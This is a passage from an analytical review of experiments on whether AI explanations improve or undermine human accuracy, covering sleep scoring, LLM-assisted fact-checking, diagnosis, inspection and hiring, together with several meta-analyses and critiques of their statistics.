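Kraft and colleagues use the ratio because recordings differ in difficulty. They argue that raw scores should not be compared when the AI's own performance varies between conditions. If a recording has noisy signals, or the clinician who scored it had unusual habits, both the AI and the technicians will match fewer of the marks in the standard. A team that scores 0.55 on such a recording has done better work than one that scores 0.55 on an easy one. Since the AI performed worse on the recordings in the transparent condition, the raw difference of 3% could understate the effect of the explanations.

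However, the ratio corrects for difficulty only if technicians' scores rise and fall in proportion to the AI's. Technicians who ignored the AI completely and scored 0.55 on every recording would have a ratio of 0.85 (0.55 ÷ 0.65) where the AI is weak and 0.73 (0.55 ÷ 0.75) where it is strong. The study would then report a gain of about 15% from the display, even though it had no effect on their scores.

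The recording that was harder for the AI may not have been harder for the technicians. The AI's F1 was 0.66 on the transparent recording and 0.75 on the opaque one. In the first pass of the two quality-control conditions, when the technicians had no help, the accuracy of their total counts was almost the same on both recordings (0.72 and 0.73). Counts are a rough guide to event-level accuracy, but if the two recordings were about equally hard for people, the ratio adjusts for a difference that did not affect the technicians.

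Kraft and colleagues warn that a high ratio does not guarantee greater accuracy. They take it to mean that technicians stayed close to the AI's proposals, possibly out of trust or compliance. That interpretation is not quite right either, because a team and an AI can have the same F1 while marking largely different events.

In quality control, comparing each technician's final score with their own first pass on the same recording is a better way to allow for difficulty. The published first-pass F1 results combine the two recordings, so this comparison cannot be made separately for each display. It can be made for counts, where accuracy improved by 0.098 with the transparent display and by 0.046 with the opaque one, but both intervals include zero. The difference favors transparency, though eight technicians and two recordings are too few to say more.

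### Counts, and how errors cancel

Doctors usually work with the number of arousals per hour rather than with individual marks, so the total count also matters. Kraft and colleagues define count accuracy as 1 ÷ (1 + the relative error), so a count 25% too high or too low gives 0.80. Median accuracy was about 0.86 in transparent quality control, 0.80 in opaque quality control and 0.74 with transparent help from the start. These values correspond to errors of roughly 16%, 25% and 35%.

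The AI counted too many arousals in all four recordings, by about 10% to 40%. Teams generally counted too few, with the smallest shortfall (14%) in transparent quality control and the largest (43%) with opaque help from the start. Averaged over the two displays, quality control reduced the shortfall by 24 percentage points. Whether the display was transparent or opaque had no reliable effect on counts.

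The benefit of quality control seems plausible, but this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of displays, because the two timings used different recordings. There is also a mechanical reason to expect this benefit. If people mark too few arousals on their own, and then add many marks and delete almost none, their totals will approach that of a generous standard whether or not the added marks are correct. For example, if the standard contains 100 arousals, a scorer who misses 40 of them and marks 40 false ones has the correct total but an F1 of only 0.60.

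### What the extra time bought

Scoring took about twice as long with transparent help as with opaque help. When suggestions were on the screen from the start, the median time was 36 minutes with the transparent display and 18 minutes with the opaque one. In the quality-control conditions, the medians were 66 minutes with the transparent display and 38 minutes with the opaque one.

These times may overstate how much time the explanations would add in daily work. The study required participants to engage meaningfully with the explanations, while a technician on a busy shift could open them only for doubtful cases. Participants also sped up once they had seen a few explanations, and some took about as long with one display as with the other. Kraft and colleagues consider the extra time justified by the gains in performance and by the technicians' ratings, which favored the transparent version.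 The performance argument is weaker if team F1 rose by only 3%.

The required engagement also makes the accuracy results harder to interpret. Technicians in the transparent conditions had more information, but they also spent longer looking at the recording and were told to consider the explanations. Any of these could help someone notice a leg movement or a change in breathing they had overlooked. An opaque condition in which technicians had to spend as long reviewing each suggestion would show whether the explanations themselves improve accuracy.

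### The technician who checked only the suggestions

One participant, HU-5, stands out in almost every result. HU-5 made 212 marks without help on the two quality-control recordings, while nobody else made more than 124. After seeing the AI's suggestions, HU-5 had 311 marks, of which 75 matched arousals in the 76-arousal consensus and 236 matched none.

When working with opaque help from the start, HU-5 looked only at the places the AI had shaded and accepted nearly all of them. This took five minutes, the shortest time for any participant in any condition. HU-5's count was also the most accurate of the eight in that condition, because the AI happened to do well on that recording.

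By the clinical standard, the participant who relied on the AI most had the best count in the least time. This fits Fok and Weld's point that deferring to a better AI can be sensible. But a technician who reads only the shaded stretches cannot find the arousals the AI missed, and it missed 41 of 233 over that whole night.

HU-5's case also complicates the comparison between displays. The only condition in which HU-5 reviewed just the suggestions was opaque help from the start, which came last. It is impossible to tell from one person whether the lack of explanations encouraged this shortcut, or whether HU-5 had become comfortable with the AI after several hours and would have done the same with any display.

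### Separating the display from the recording

The same eight technicians could have provided a much clearer answer without scoring a single extra recording. They would only have needed to rotate the recordings through the conditions, for example like this:

| Technicians | Recording A | Recording B | Recording C | Recording D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Start, opaque | Start, transparent | Quality control, opaque | Quality control, transparent |
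| 3 and 4 | Start, transparent | Quality control, opaque | Quality control, transparent | Start, opaque |
| 5 and 6 | Quality control, opaque | Quality control, transparent | Start, opaque | Start, transparent |
| 7 and 8 | Quality control, transparent | Start, opaque | Start, transparent | Quality control, opaque |

Each person still scores four recordings and works once under each condition. But every recording now appears under every condition, so a difficult patient lowers all four averages equally, and dividing by the AI's score is unnecessary. However, comparing one technician's results on two displays again means comparing two patients, which adds noise that averages out only across the group. With two people in each cell, a moderate effect would be hard to detect, and four patients are still too few to represent a clinic's workload. A larger study would need more technicians and more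 patients.

Another option is to have each person score the same recording twice. In *World of ScoreCraft*, Holm, Óskarsson and colleagues (2026) had 16 sleep technologists assign sleep stages to one hour of recording with and without suggestions, in random order and a week apart. The technologists did this for a conventional recording and one from simpler equipment that patients attach themselves. In the assisted session, half of the segments came with a suggestion. All the suggestions came from one human scorer, but the software labeled half of them as coming from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

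On the conventional recording, accuracy was 85.4% without suggestions, 90.8% on segments with a correct suggestion and 82.1% on segments with an incorrect one. On the simpler equipment, which most participants had never scored before, the figures were 81.5%, 88.0% and 74.2%. Wrong suggestions seem to reduce accuracy more when scorers are unfamiliar with the type of recording. Part of the difference between correct and incorrect suggestions may reflect how difficult the segments were. A suggestion counted as correct if it matched the majority of the participants' own unaided scores, and segments on which one scorer agrees with the majority tend to be easier. The label made no significant difference to accuracy.

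Holm and colleagues did not test explanations. A follow-up study could add them to half of the assisted sessions and place the planted errors at random. This would show directly whether explanations help technicians reject wrong suggestions or make them more likely to accept them. Such a study of arousal scoring would also need an answer key that does not depend on its participants. Kraft and colleagues recommend an independent panel of experts. The panel's marks would favor neither unaided technicians nor the AI, provided that the panel had not also supplied the AI's training data.

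## Raters who check facts with an AI assistant

Fact-checking lets researchers test the parts of a transparent display separately, which was not possible in the sleep study. A language model that checks a claim produces search results, quotations, reasoning and a verdict as separate pieces of text, and researchers can show or hide each one. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, did this with ten groups of raters. The team wanted to know how AI could improve the human ratings that developers use to train and evaluate AI systems.

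### One assistant, ten groups of raters

The raters judged sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why some lakes are green, says that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Raters could search the web before deciding whether every factual claim in the sentence was accurate. Three people with special training also checked each of 1,918 sentences, and their majority view served as the reference standard. The raters were online workers from a pool that the researchers had filtered for general competence but not for skill at checking facts.

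The assistant was a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to split a sentence into separate claims, search the web, pick out word-for-word quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. It checked every sentence 50 times. The most common verdict became its final one, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that agreed with that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable attempts agreed, the confidence would be 0.61.

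Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided raters was about 11 percentage points more accurate. It would therefore make sense to have people rate these sentences. Jain and colleagues asked whether the assistant could still help them do so.

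One of the ten groups worked without the assistant, and the other nine each saw a different display. Nobody was in more than one group. All ten groups rated sentences from the same set, so hard sentences did not put one display at a disadvantage. In the sleep study, a hard recording could do so.

The displays combined these pieces:

- Search results: the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
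- Evidence: a short numbered list of the quotations that the AI considered most relevant. The search results always appeared with it.
- Reasoning: an explanation of whether each claim is accurate, with references to the quotations.
- Verdict: the AI's rating of the sentence, and of each claim if the reasoning also appeared.
- Confidence: a percentage, with a label of low, medium or high.

One group saw a "debate" made up of two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other arguing that it was not. Every display also carried warnings that the AI could be wrong or misleading.

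The display with search results and evidence includes no suggested score, so it is neither opaque nor transparent assistance in the usual sense.

### Evidence helped, and argument cut both ways

The table gives the accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences.

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
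| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(A figure caption in the paper gives the unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical tests use 67.3%, and only that number fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts. The 45% follows from the other two numbers in its row.)

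Only the display of search results with evidence significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. It helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but badly misled raters when it was wrong.

The formula for yes-or-no scores shows why these two effects nearly canceled out. Without the assistant, raters happened to agree with 71.3% of the AI's correct verdicts and 38.5% of its wrong ones. When they saw its reasoning and verdict, these shares rose to 86% and about 55%. Accuracy therefore rose by 0.605 × 14.7 − 0.395 × 16.5, or about 2.4 points. Evidence alone raised agreement with correct verdicts by only 8 points, but it slightly lowered agreement with wrong ones, so accuracy rose by about 6 points.

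If raters kept agreeing with the AI at the same rates, showing them its reasoning and verdict would work better than showing evidence alone once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. But on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than the raters it assisted, so there was little reason to use human raters.

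The harm from showing raters the AI's reasoning with a wrong verdict is better established than the benefit of showing them evidence. The drop in accuracy has a p-value below 0.001, which would pass a strict correction for testing nine displays against the same baseline. The overall gain from evidence would not pass that correction, with a p-value of 0.023. Accuracy was 73.3% with evidence alone and 69.8% when the display added reasoning and a verdict, but this difference was not statistically significant.

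It is less clear which element first causes harm. A wrong verdict significantly lowered accuracy when it came with a confidence value, but neither a wrong verdict alone nor reasoning without a verdict did. Jain and colleagues conclude that raters tend to over-rely on a verdict when something else supports it. However, the largest non-significant drop was almost as big as the drop for a verdict with confidence (0.34 and 0.36 in log-odds). The data fit a gradual increase in harm as the display gives stronger support for an answer at least as well as they fit a sharp boundary.

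The debate display neither helped nor harmed raters, who may have ignored it because it contained twice as much text as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

### More time and more money

All nine displays made raters slower, as the transparent display did in the sleep study. But raters who saw only search results took the longest and were barely more accurate than raters without help, so extra reading time alone does not explain why evidence improved accuracy. The AI's selection of a few useful quotations from a long list of results seems to have mattered.

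The researchers also repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled a rater's hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, the bonus raised unaided raters' accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%. But wrong verdicts still made raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict far less accurate than unaided raters with the same bonus.

By contrast, a larger bonus reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. One likely reason for the difference is that anyone who made the effort could solve a maze, while a rater who suspects an argument about nutrition or history may search for some time without finding the flaw.

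The benefit of evidence was also smaller among raters with a bonus. They reached 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A wrong verdict can rest on good evidence

Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as a loss of accuracy, compared with unaided raters, on sentences where the AI's final verdict is wrong. They point out that this definition overlooks cases where relying on the AI helps despite a wrong verdict. For example, the AI might find a page with the correct date and quote it accurately, but then misread it. A rater who reads the quotation and answers correctly has relied on the AI's work and benefited from it. A fairer measure would be based on whether each quotation and each step of the reasoning was sound, as well as the conclusion.

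The caveat matters most for the claim that evidence did no harm. The 64.0% accuracy on sentences where the AI's verdict was wrong may combine raters who recognized poor evidence with raters who made good use of sound evidence. These raters also never saw a verdict, so they had none to reject. The result shows that the quotations were safe to display on these sentences, but not that raters can recognize the AI's mistakes.

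This problem affects the finding about argued verdicts less. Raters in both groups could read the same quotations for the same sentences. If some quotations pointed to the correct answer, raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict could have used them too, yet their accuracy was about 19 points lower. The added argument therefore led them away from the right answer, whatever the quality of the evidence.

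### Practiced raters gained nothing

In a later wave, Jain and colleagues had four groups rate the full set of sentences. The first worked alone, the second saw evidence, the third also saw the reasoning and verdict, and the fourth saw everything, including the confidence value. Many of these raters had already worked on this task or similar ones. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters now scored 74.1%, slightly higher than the earlier group that had seen evidence.

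Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full display lowered accuracy to 70.0%. The display with reasoning and a verdict but no confidence value had no significant effect.

Practice is the most natural explanation for the improvement. Someone who has checked hundreds of sentences knows what to search for and which sites to believe, and has less need for quotations supplied by someone else. But the wave was open to the whole pool and did not track the same people throughout, so part of the improvement could reflect who chose to come back.

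The same issue affects the paper's most prominent result. When the AI decided the sentences it was confident about and raters with evidence decided the rest, overall accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help. However, the raters with evidence came from an extra run open to all previous participants, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have contributed to their high accuracy. In the later wave, where the unaided group was also experienced, accuracy under the same arrangement was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

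### What people open when the evidence is one click away

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave all 208 participants access to evidence and varied the written explanation instead. Each participant saw eight claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, such as the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. An AI labeled each claim true or false and gave a certainty percentage. The researchers chose the claims so that the AI labeled half of them correctly, and so that both its correct and incorrect labels included some it was certain about and some it was not.

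One group read an explanation of the AI's verdict, and another read an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain. Both explanations quoted the evidence. A third group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Everyone could click to open two short documents that the AI had based its answer on, but the names of their sources were not shown.

In a small pilot, people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, because the documents were often enough to settle the claim. Warren and colleagues therefore limited participants to five minutes per claim and asked them whether they would use the AI's prediction or do more research, instead of whether the claim was true. The experiment thus measures reliance directly, but not how accurately people would have labeled the claims.

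| | Restated verdict only | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Decisions that participants said they based on evidence | 67.8% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Decisions that participants said they based on the explanation | 34.4% | 61.4% | 59.5% |

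The type of explanation made no significant difference to reliance. All three groups used correct predictions about twice as often as wrong ones. People shown the explanation of the verdict accepted both correct and wrong predictions slightly more often, and with about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Participants who were given a written explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, presumably because the explanation already quoted the parts that seemed to matter. Explanations therefore reduced one visible sign of critical reflection. This did not noticeably increase over-reliance in this study, but the documents were short and the AI's mistakes were fairly easy to spot. For example, the AI judged the tea-bag claim "true", although one document plainly says that not all tea bags contain plastic. Warren and colleagues caution that cherry-picked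 quotations could be harder to detect in longer or more complex material.

They also suggest that access to evidence may have kept explanations from causing over-reliance. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it had no group without access to evidence. The argued verdicts in Jain and colleagues' experiment also came with quotations, and they still misled raters.

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier question-answering study that they cite, people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The difference may be due to convenience, since the documents opened on the same screen. Participants may also have read more because they were asked whether to rely on the AI.

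### Trust and checking pull apart

After the eight claims, participants filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the AI. Those who reported more trust said they had based more of their decisions on the AI's explanations (a correlation of 0.26) and fewer on the evidence (−0.29). Both relationships are weak, with trust accounting for about 7% of the variation in the use of explanations and 8% in the use of evidence. Trust better predicted how often people followed the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which reprints the study, also reports this result.

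Participants answered the questionnaire at the end, so it can't show whether distrust led them to check the evidence or checking led them to distrust the AI. Both are equally possible. One participant described the first: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". But the AI was wrong about half of the claims, so people who used the evidence carefully had more opportunity to discover its mistakes and lose trust in it. Other participants wrote that they trusted the AI less when its verdict contradicted the evidence.

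The published figures also appear inconsistent. Across all participants, those with higher trust followed the AI more often, but the paper reports the opposite within each of the three groups. Because the groups had similar average trust and followed the AI about equally often, these results are very unlikely to both be true, and one set probably has the wrong signs.

If the weak link between distrust and the use of evidence is real, a display that raises reported trust could also lead scorers to pay less attention to the sources. A designer might still count the higher trust rating as a success.

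### Quotations against arguments

Three other studies help to separate the effect of evidence from that of a written rationale. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 online workers check claims with either passages from a search engine or explanations from a language model. People relied too much on the explanations when these were wrong. Showing an argument for each side reduced this overreliance, but did not make people significantly more accurate than the search passages did. Jain and colleagues extended this comparison to sentences where the AI was unsure, and separated the quotations from the rest of the AI's output.

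*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Participants checked details that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had planted plausible errors in about 30% of the details. One group had only the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard keyword-based search method selected as the best matches for the AI's answer. A third read a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

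Both shortcuts saved time. People who saw the paragraphs judged the details about as accurately as people with the full article, though Irons and colleagues suggest that people may still need the full source for more complex details. People who read explanations trusted the AI more and caught fewer errors, even though some explanations pointed out that the answer was wrong. The model was told to justify every answer, so its explanations were one-sided. A model told to look for mistakes might have done better.

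*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested rationales without quoted evidence on a wider range of problems, including long texts, specialist questions and attempts to detect deception. Participants saw an AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the items where the AI was least confident, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, almost the same as the AI's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right and a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

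Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, but accuracy did not fall on the items the AI got wrong. The rationales did not help on those items, but they did no measurable harm. The researchers also report that people tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

These experiments suggest that the useful part of transparency in fact-checking is a short selection of quotations from sources outside the model, which a rater can compare with the claim, as the verification account requires. A written rationale mainly moves people toward the AI's answer, which improves their accuracy only if the AI is right often enough. But quotations can also persuade. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants found passages with statistics more credible, although they did not know where the numbers came from.

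Evidence of this kind saves raters the work of finding it, which would explain why beginners benefited and practiced raters did not. Sleep technicians already have all the evidence on the screen, because the evidence is the recorded signals. The software can direct them to the right few seconds, but it does so by shading a stretch as a probable arousal, which is also its suggested score. In that task, a designer cannot easily offer the evidence without the suggestion.

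## Experiments in diagnosis, hiring and inspection, and the pooled results

Doctors, recruiters and factory inspectors, like sleep technicians, usually have the evidence in front of them, so what they mainly learn from an explanation is why the AI suggests a particular answer. Experiments on such work have had very different results, and researchers have statistically combined many studies in several meta-analyses to look for an overall pattern.

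### Medical students with good and bad advice

For *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 medical students through a large teaching hospital in China. Each student read 15 cases from a bank of exam questions and, for each case, divided 100 points among five possible drugs according to how likely they thought each was to be correct. In one case, a 68-year-old man who had a heart attack five years ago needs a drug to lower his blood fats. The students then saw an AI's advice and divided the points again. They earned more when they gave more points to the correct drug.

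The advice came from GPT-4o, which answered 73.4% of the question bank correctly. The students scored 61.7% on a short test beforehand. Half of them, chosen at random, also read a paragraph of medical reasoning with each piece of advice.

Accuracy here means the share of points a student finally gave to the correct drug. When the AI was right, explanations raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7%, a gain of 6.3 percentage points. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy from 14.3% to 9.4%, a loss of 4.9 percentage points. The net gain is 0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9, or 3.3 percentage points. By the accuracy condition, explanations with these effects would raise accuracy on average whenever the AI is right more than 4.9 ÷ (6.3 + 4.9), or 44%, of the time.

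That threshold is low partly because students' accuracy could not fall much further. After wrong advice without an explanation, they gave the correct drug only 14.3% of their points. Adding an explanation reduced that share by about a third.

The loss was much larger among students whose first answer was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, explanations lowered these students' accuracy from 35.7% to 21.3%. Students whose first answer was wrong gained almost as much from explanations of correct advice, going from 74.6% to 88.4%. The published averages imply that students started with the right answer in about 60% of the cases the AI got right, but only about 30% of those it got wrong. This overlap in errors kept the average loss small. An experienced doctor would presumably be right more often where the AI is wrong, so explanations could lower their accuracy more.

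Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to believe the AI was to move their points as far as these students did. After correct advice with explanations, the figure was 88.2%, which they stress is about 15 percentage points too high. But it was already 83.9% without explanations, so explanations account for only 4.3 percentage points of the excess. After wrong advice, explanations raised the figure by 3.3 percentage points. Explanations thus led students to give similar amounts of extra weight to good and bad advice, as the persuasion account predicts.

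Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. Explaining wrong advice lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with a single recommendation and by 6.6 points with percentages. Khanna and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty makes misleading explanations more harmful. However, the difference between the two drops is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Students who saw percentages were also more accurate after wrong advice when it came without an explanation. Even with an explanation, their accuracy was 11.6%, compared with 10.4% for students who saw a single recommendation and no explanation.

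Another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6 for the same 3,855 decisions. It also reports a net gain of 3.2 points, but its gain and loss figures would give only about 1.9. The figures of 6.3 and 4.9 do fit the published net gain.

### Heat maps on circuit boards and chest X-rays

The best-known positive result comes from two experiments in which people did tasks from their own jobs. For *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland to inspect 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. They also asked 113 radiologists in the United States to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, where a score below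 90 suggested a problem. A randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heat map showing which areas of the image influenced the score.

Only 14% of the images showed a defect or a lesion, so someone who passed every image would be right 86% of the time. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of problem images that people caught and the share of clean images that they passed. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. The heat maps did not slow people down, whereas the sleep technicians took about twice as long with explanations.

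The published rates also show how often the AI was wrong. In the factory, it caught 92.9% of the 28 defective boards, which is 26, and its balanced accuracy of 95.6% means that it passed 169 of the 172 good ones. It therefore made five errors on 200 boards. The same calculation gives five errors on the 50 X-rays. The accuracy condition can then be applied to all three groups:

| | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
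|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 97.5% | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% | +5.2 points |
| Radiologists | 90.0% | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% | +8.0 points |
| Medical students | 73.4% | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% | +3.3 points |

Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit to experts following the AI more when it was right and overruling it more when it was wrong. This was true of the factory workers, but radiologists with heat maps followed the AI more in both cases, as the medical students did. The radiologists gained more overall than the factory workers only because they had rejected so many correct predictions without heat maps and the AI was rarely wrong. Each experiment included only five AI errors, so the results for wrong predictions could be quite different with another set of images.

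Heat maps improved the radiologists' accuracy only by reducing false alarms. Radiologists with heat maps and those without both caught 90.4% of the lesions, but those with heat maps passed about 77% of the clean X-rays, compared with about 68% for those without. The AI alone passed 93% of the clean X-rays but missed two of the seven with lesions. It was right on 90% of all the images, compared with 79% for radiologists with heat maps, but the radiologists had the higher balanced accuracy. A hospital that considers a missed lesion far worse than a false alarm would prefer the radiologists.

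The factory workers could check the heat map against a picture of a faultless board, shown next to each board they inspected, to see whether a component was missing at the highlighted spot. Fok and Weld consider this kind of check necessary. The radiologists could not check their heat maps this way, because a radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Checking the boards also took little expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with untrained online workers, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

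The opaque display in these experiments was also unusually bare. A worker who saw a score of 40 knew that something might be wrong but not where, and had about ten seconds to search each board. Much of the benefit may have come from knowing where to look. Sleep technicians already get that information from the shading in the opaque version, so the factory result is weak evidence that further explanation would help them.

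Later experiments have not found the same improvement in catching errors. Khanna and colleagues found the opposite, and two other experiments point to further ways explanations can do harm.

### Knowledge that only the person has

A scorer may know something the AI doesn't, such as that a patient's sensor came loose during the night. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether people still use such knowledge after they read an AI's reasoning. In the study, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. They studied ten past hiring decisions. Then, for each new candidate, they decided whether to hire, saw an AI's recommendation and decided again.

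For the first 20 candidates, both the participant and the AI had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also had a rating for personality fit, as if from an interview. Chen and colleagues told participants that the AI never had this rating. A formula determined the correct decisions and gave personality fit the most weight. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the personality rating and less accurate than people with it.

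One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. The others saw either one line of reasoning or three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy once the person knows more | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

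Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates excessive trust, which keeps people from making full use of what they know. They call agreement with the AI "trust", although it measures reliance. But participants did not ignore their extra knowledge, because even with extensive reasoning, they agreed with the AI less often once they had that knowledge, and their accuracy rose by 15 points.

The smaller gain also overstates how much knowledge went unused. Each group's gain is measured from its own accuracy on the first 20 candidates, where Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy. A group that starts higher gains less even if it ends up just as accurate. The agreement rates for the last 20 candidates do not depend on this starting point, and they show that people shown reasoning deferred more to an AI they knew was missing the most important rating. But these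 rates combine correct and incorrect recommendations, so they cannot show how much of the extra agreement was mistaken.

Chen and colleagues had also streamlined the reasoning shown on the screen, so it was tidier than a model's raw output, and every line of argument ended at the AI's recommendation. One reason to show a model's reasoning is that signs of uncertainty and reversals in it could warn readers. An edited version with a single conclusion gives readers little chance to see them.

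### Trust and responsibility in a car-price task

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), studied the psychological process by which explanations might lead to over-reliance. They asked 200 online participants whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. After judging each car, participants saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw how much each feature of the car, such as its age or make, had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers' model was 98% accurate, but they altered the data for some cars so that half of its answers in the experiment were wrong.

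If an AI is right half the time, explanations that only made every answer more convincing would not change average accuracy. Participants changed an average of 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the AI made them slightly less accurate. The published correlations imply that people with explanations made about 0.3 more harmful changes and 0.1 more helpful ones over the twelve cars. With 200 participants, both differences could easily be due to chance.

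The argument that explanations do harm relies instead on a questionnaire that participants filled in after the twelve cars. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people who rated it higher on either abandoned more right answers. After accounting for both ratings, Matschak and colleagues found that people who considered the AI more transparent abandoned fewer right answers. They infer that transparency helps people notice errors but also encourages them to defer to the AI, and that these effects counteract each other.

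This may be what happens, but the experiment cannot establish it because the researchers randomly assigned the explanations, not people's opinions of the AI. Following the AI often might itself lead someone to hold it more responsible later. Overall perceived transparency was also related almost equally to harmful and helpful changes (0.173 and 0.174 on a standardized scale), so people who found the AI transparent seem to have followed it more often whether it was right or wrong.

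### The correlation between explainability and trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. This correlation is weak, with explainability accounting for only about 4% of the variation in trust. An estimated 78% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance.

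Such a correlation depends heavily on what counts as explainability. In the car-price experiment, people's ratings of the AI's transparency had a correlation of 0.77 with their trust in its competence, but the correlation between actually receiving explanations and trust was only 0.10. The higher correlation shows that people who like one aspect of a system tend to like others. The lower one is more relevant to designers who want to know whether adding explanations will change people's trust.

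Atf and Lewis treat explainability as a single variable. They also combine 60 studies that measured trust with questionnaires and 30 that used interviews or observation. Their average shows that explainability and trust tend to go together, but a clinic cannot use it to predict how much switching on explanations would raise its technicians' trust.

### Explanations and performance

Meta-analyses of performance use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread between individuals. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.5 means the groups' averages differ by five points.

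Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, analyzed 370 results from 106 experiments. People with an AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and whether the person or the AI is better at it.

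That finding comes from comparing experiments that used explanations with experiments that did not, and the two groups differed in many other ways. For instance, researchers might add explanations mostly to difficult tasks. The authors also suspect that explanations work better in some settings than in others, but they had too few studies to test this.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, makes a more direct comparison, using only experiments that randomly gave participants either an AI's prediction or the same kind of help with an explanation. Across 68 comparisons with about 7,700 participants, explanations improved performance by a *g* of 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). With a standard deviation of ten percentage points, that is a gain of less than one point.

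Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as how researchers assigned participants to groups and whom they excluded. The benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not significantly different from zero. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that show the influence of each feature, those that show similar examples and those that show what would have changed the AI's answer.

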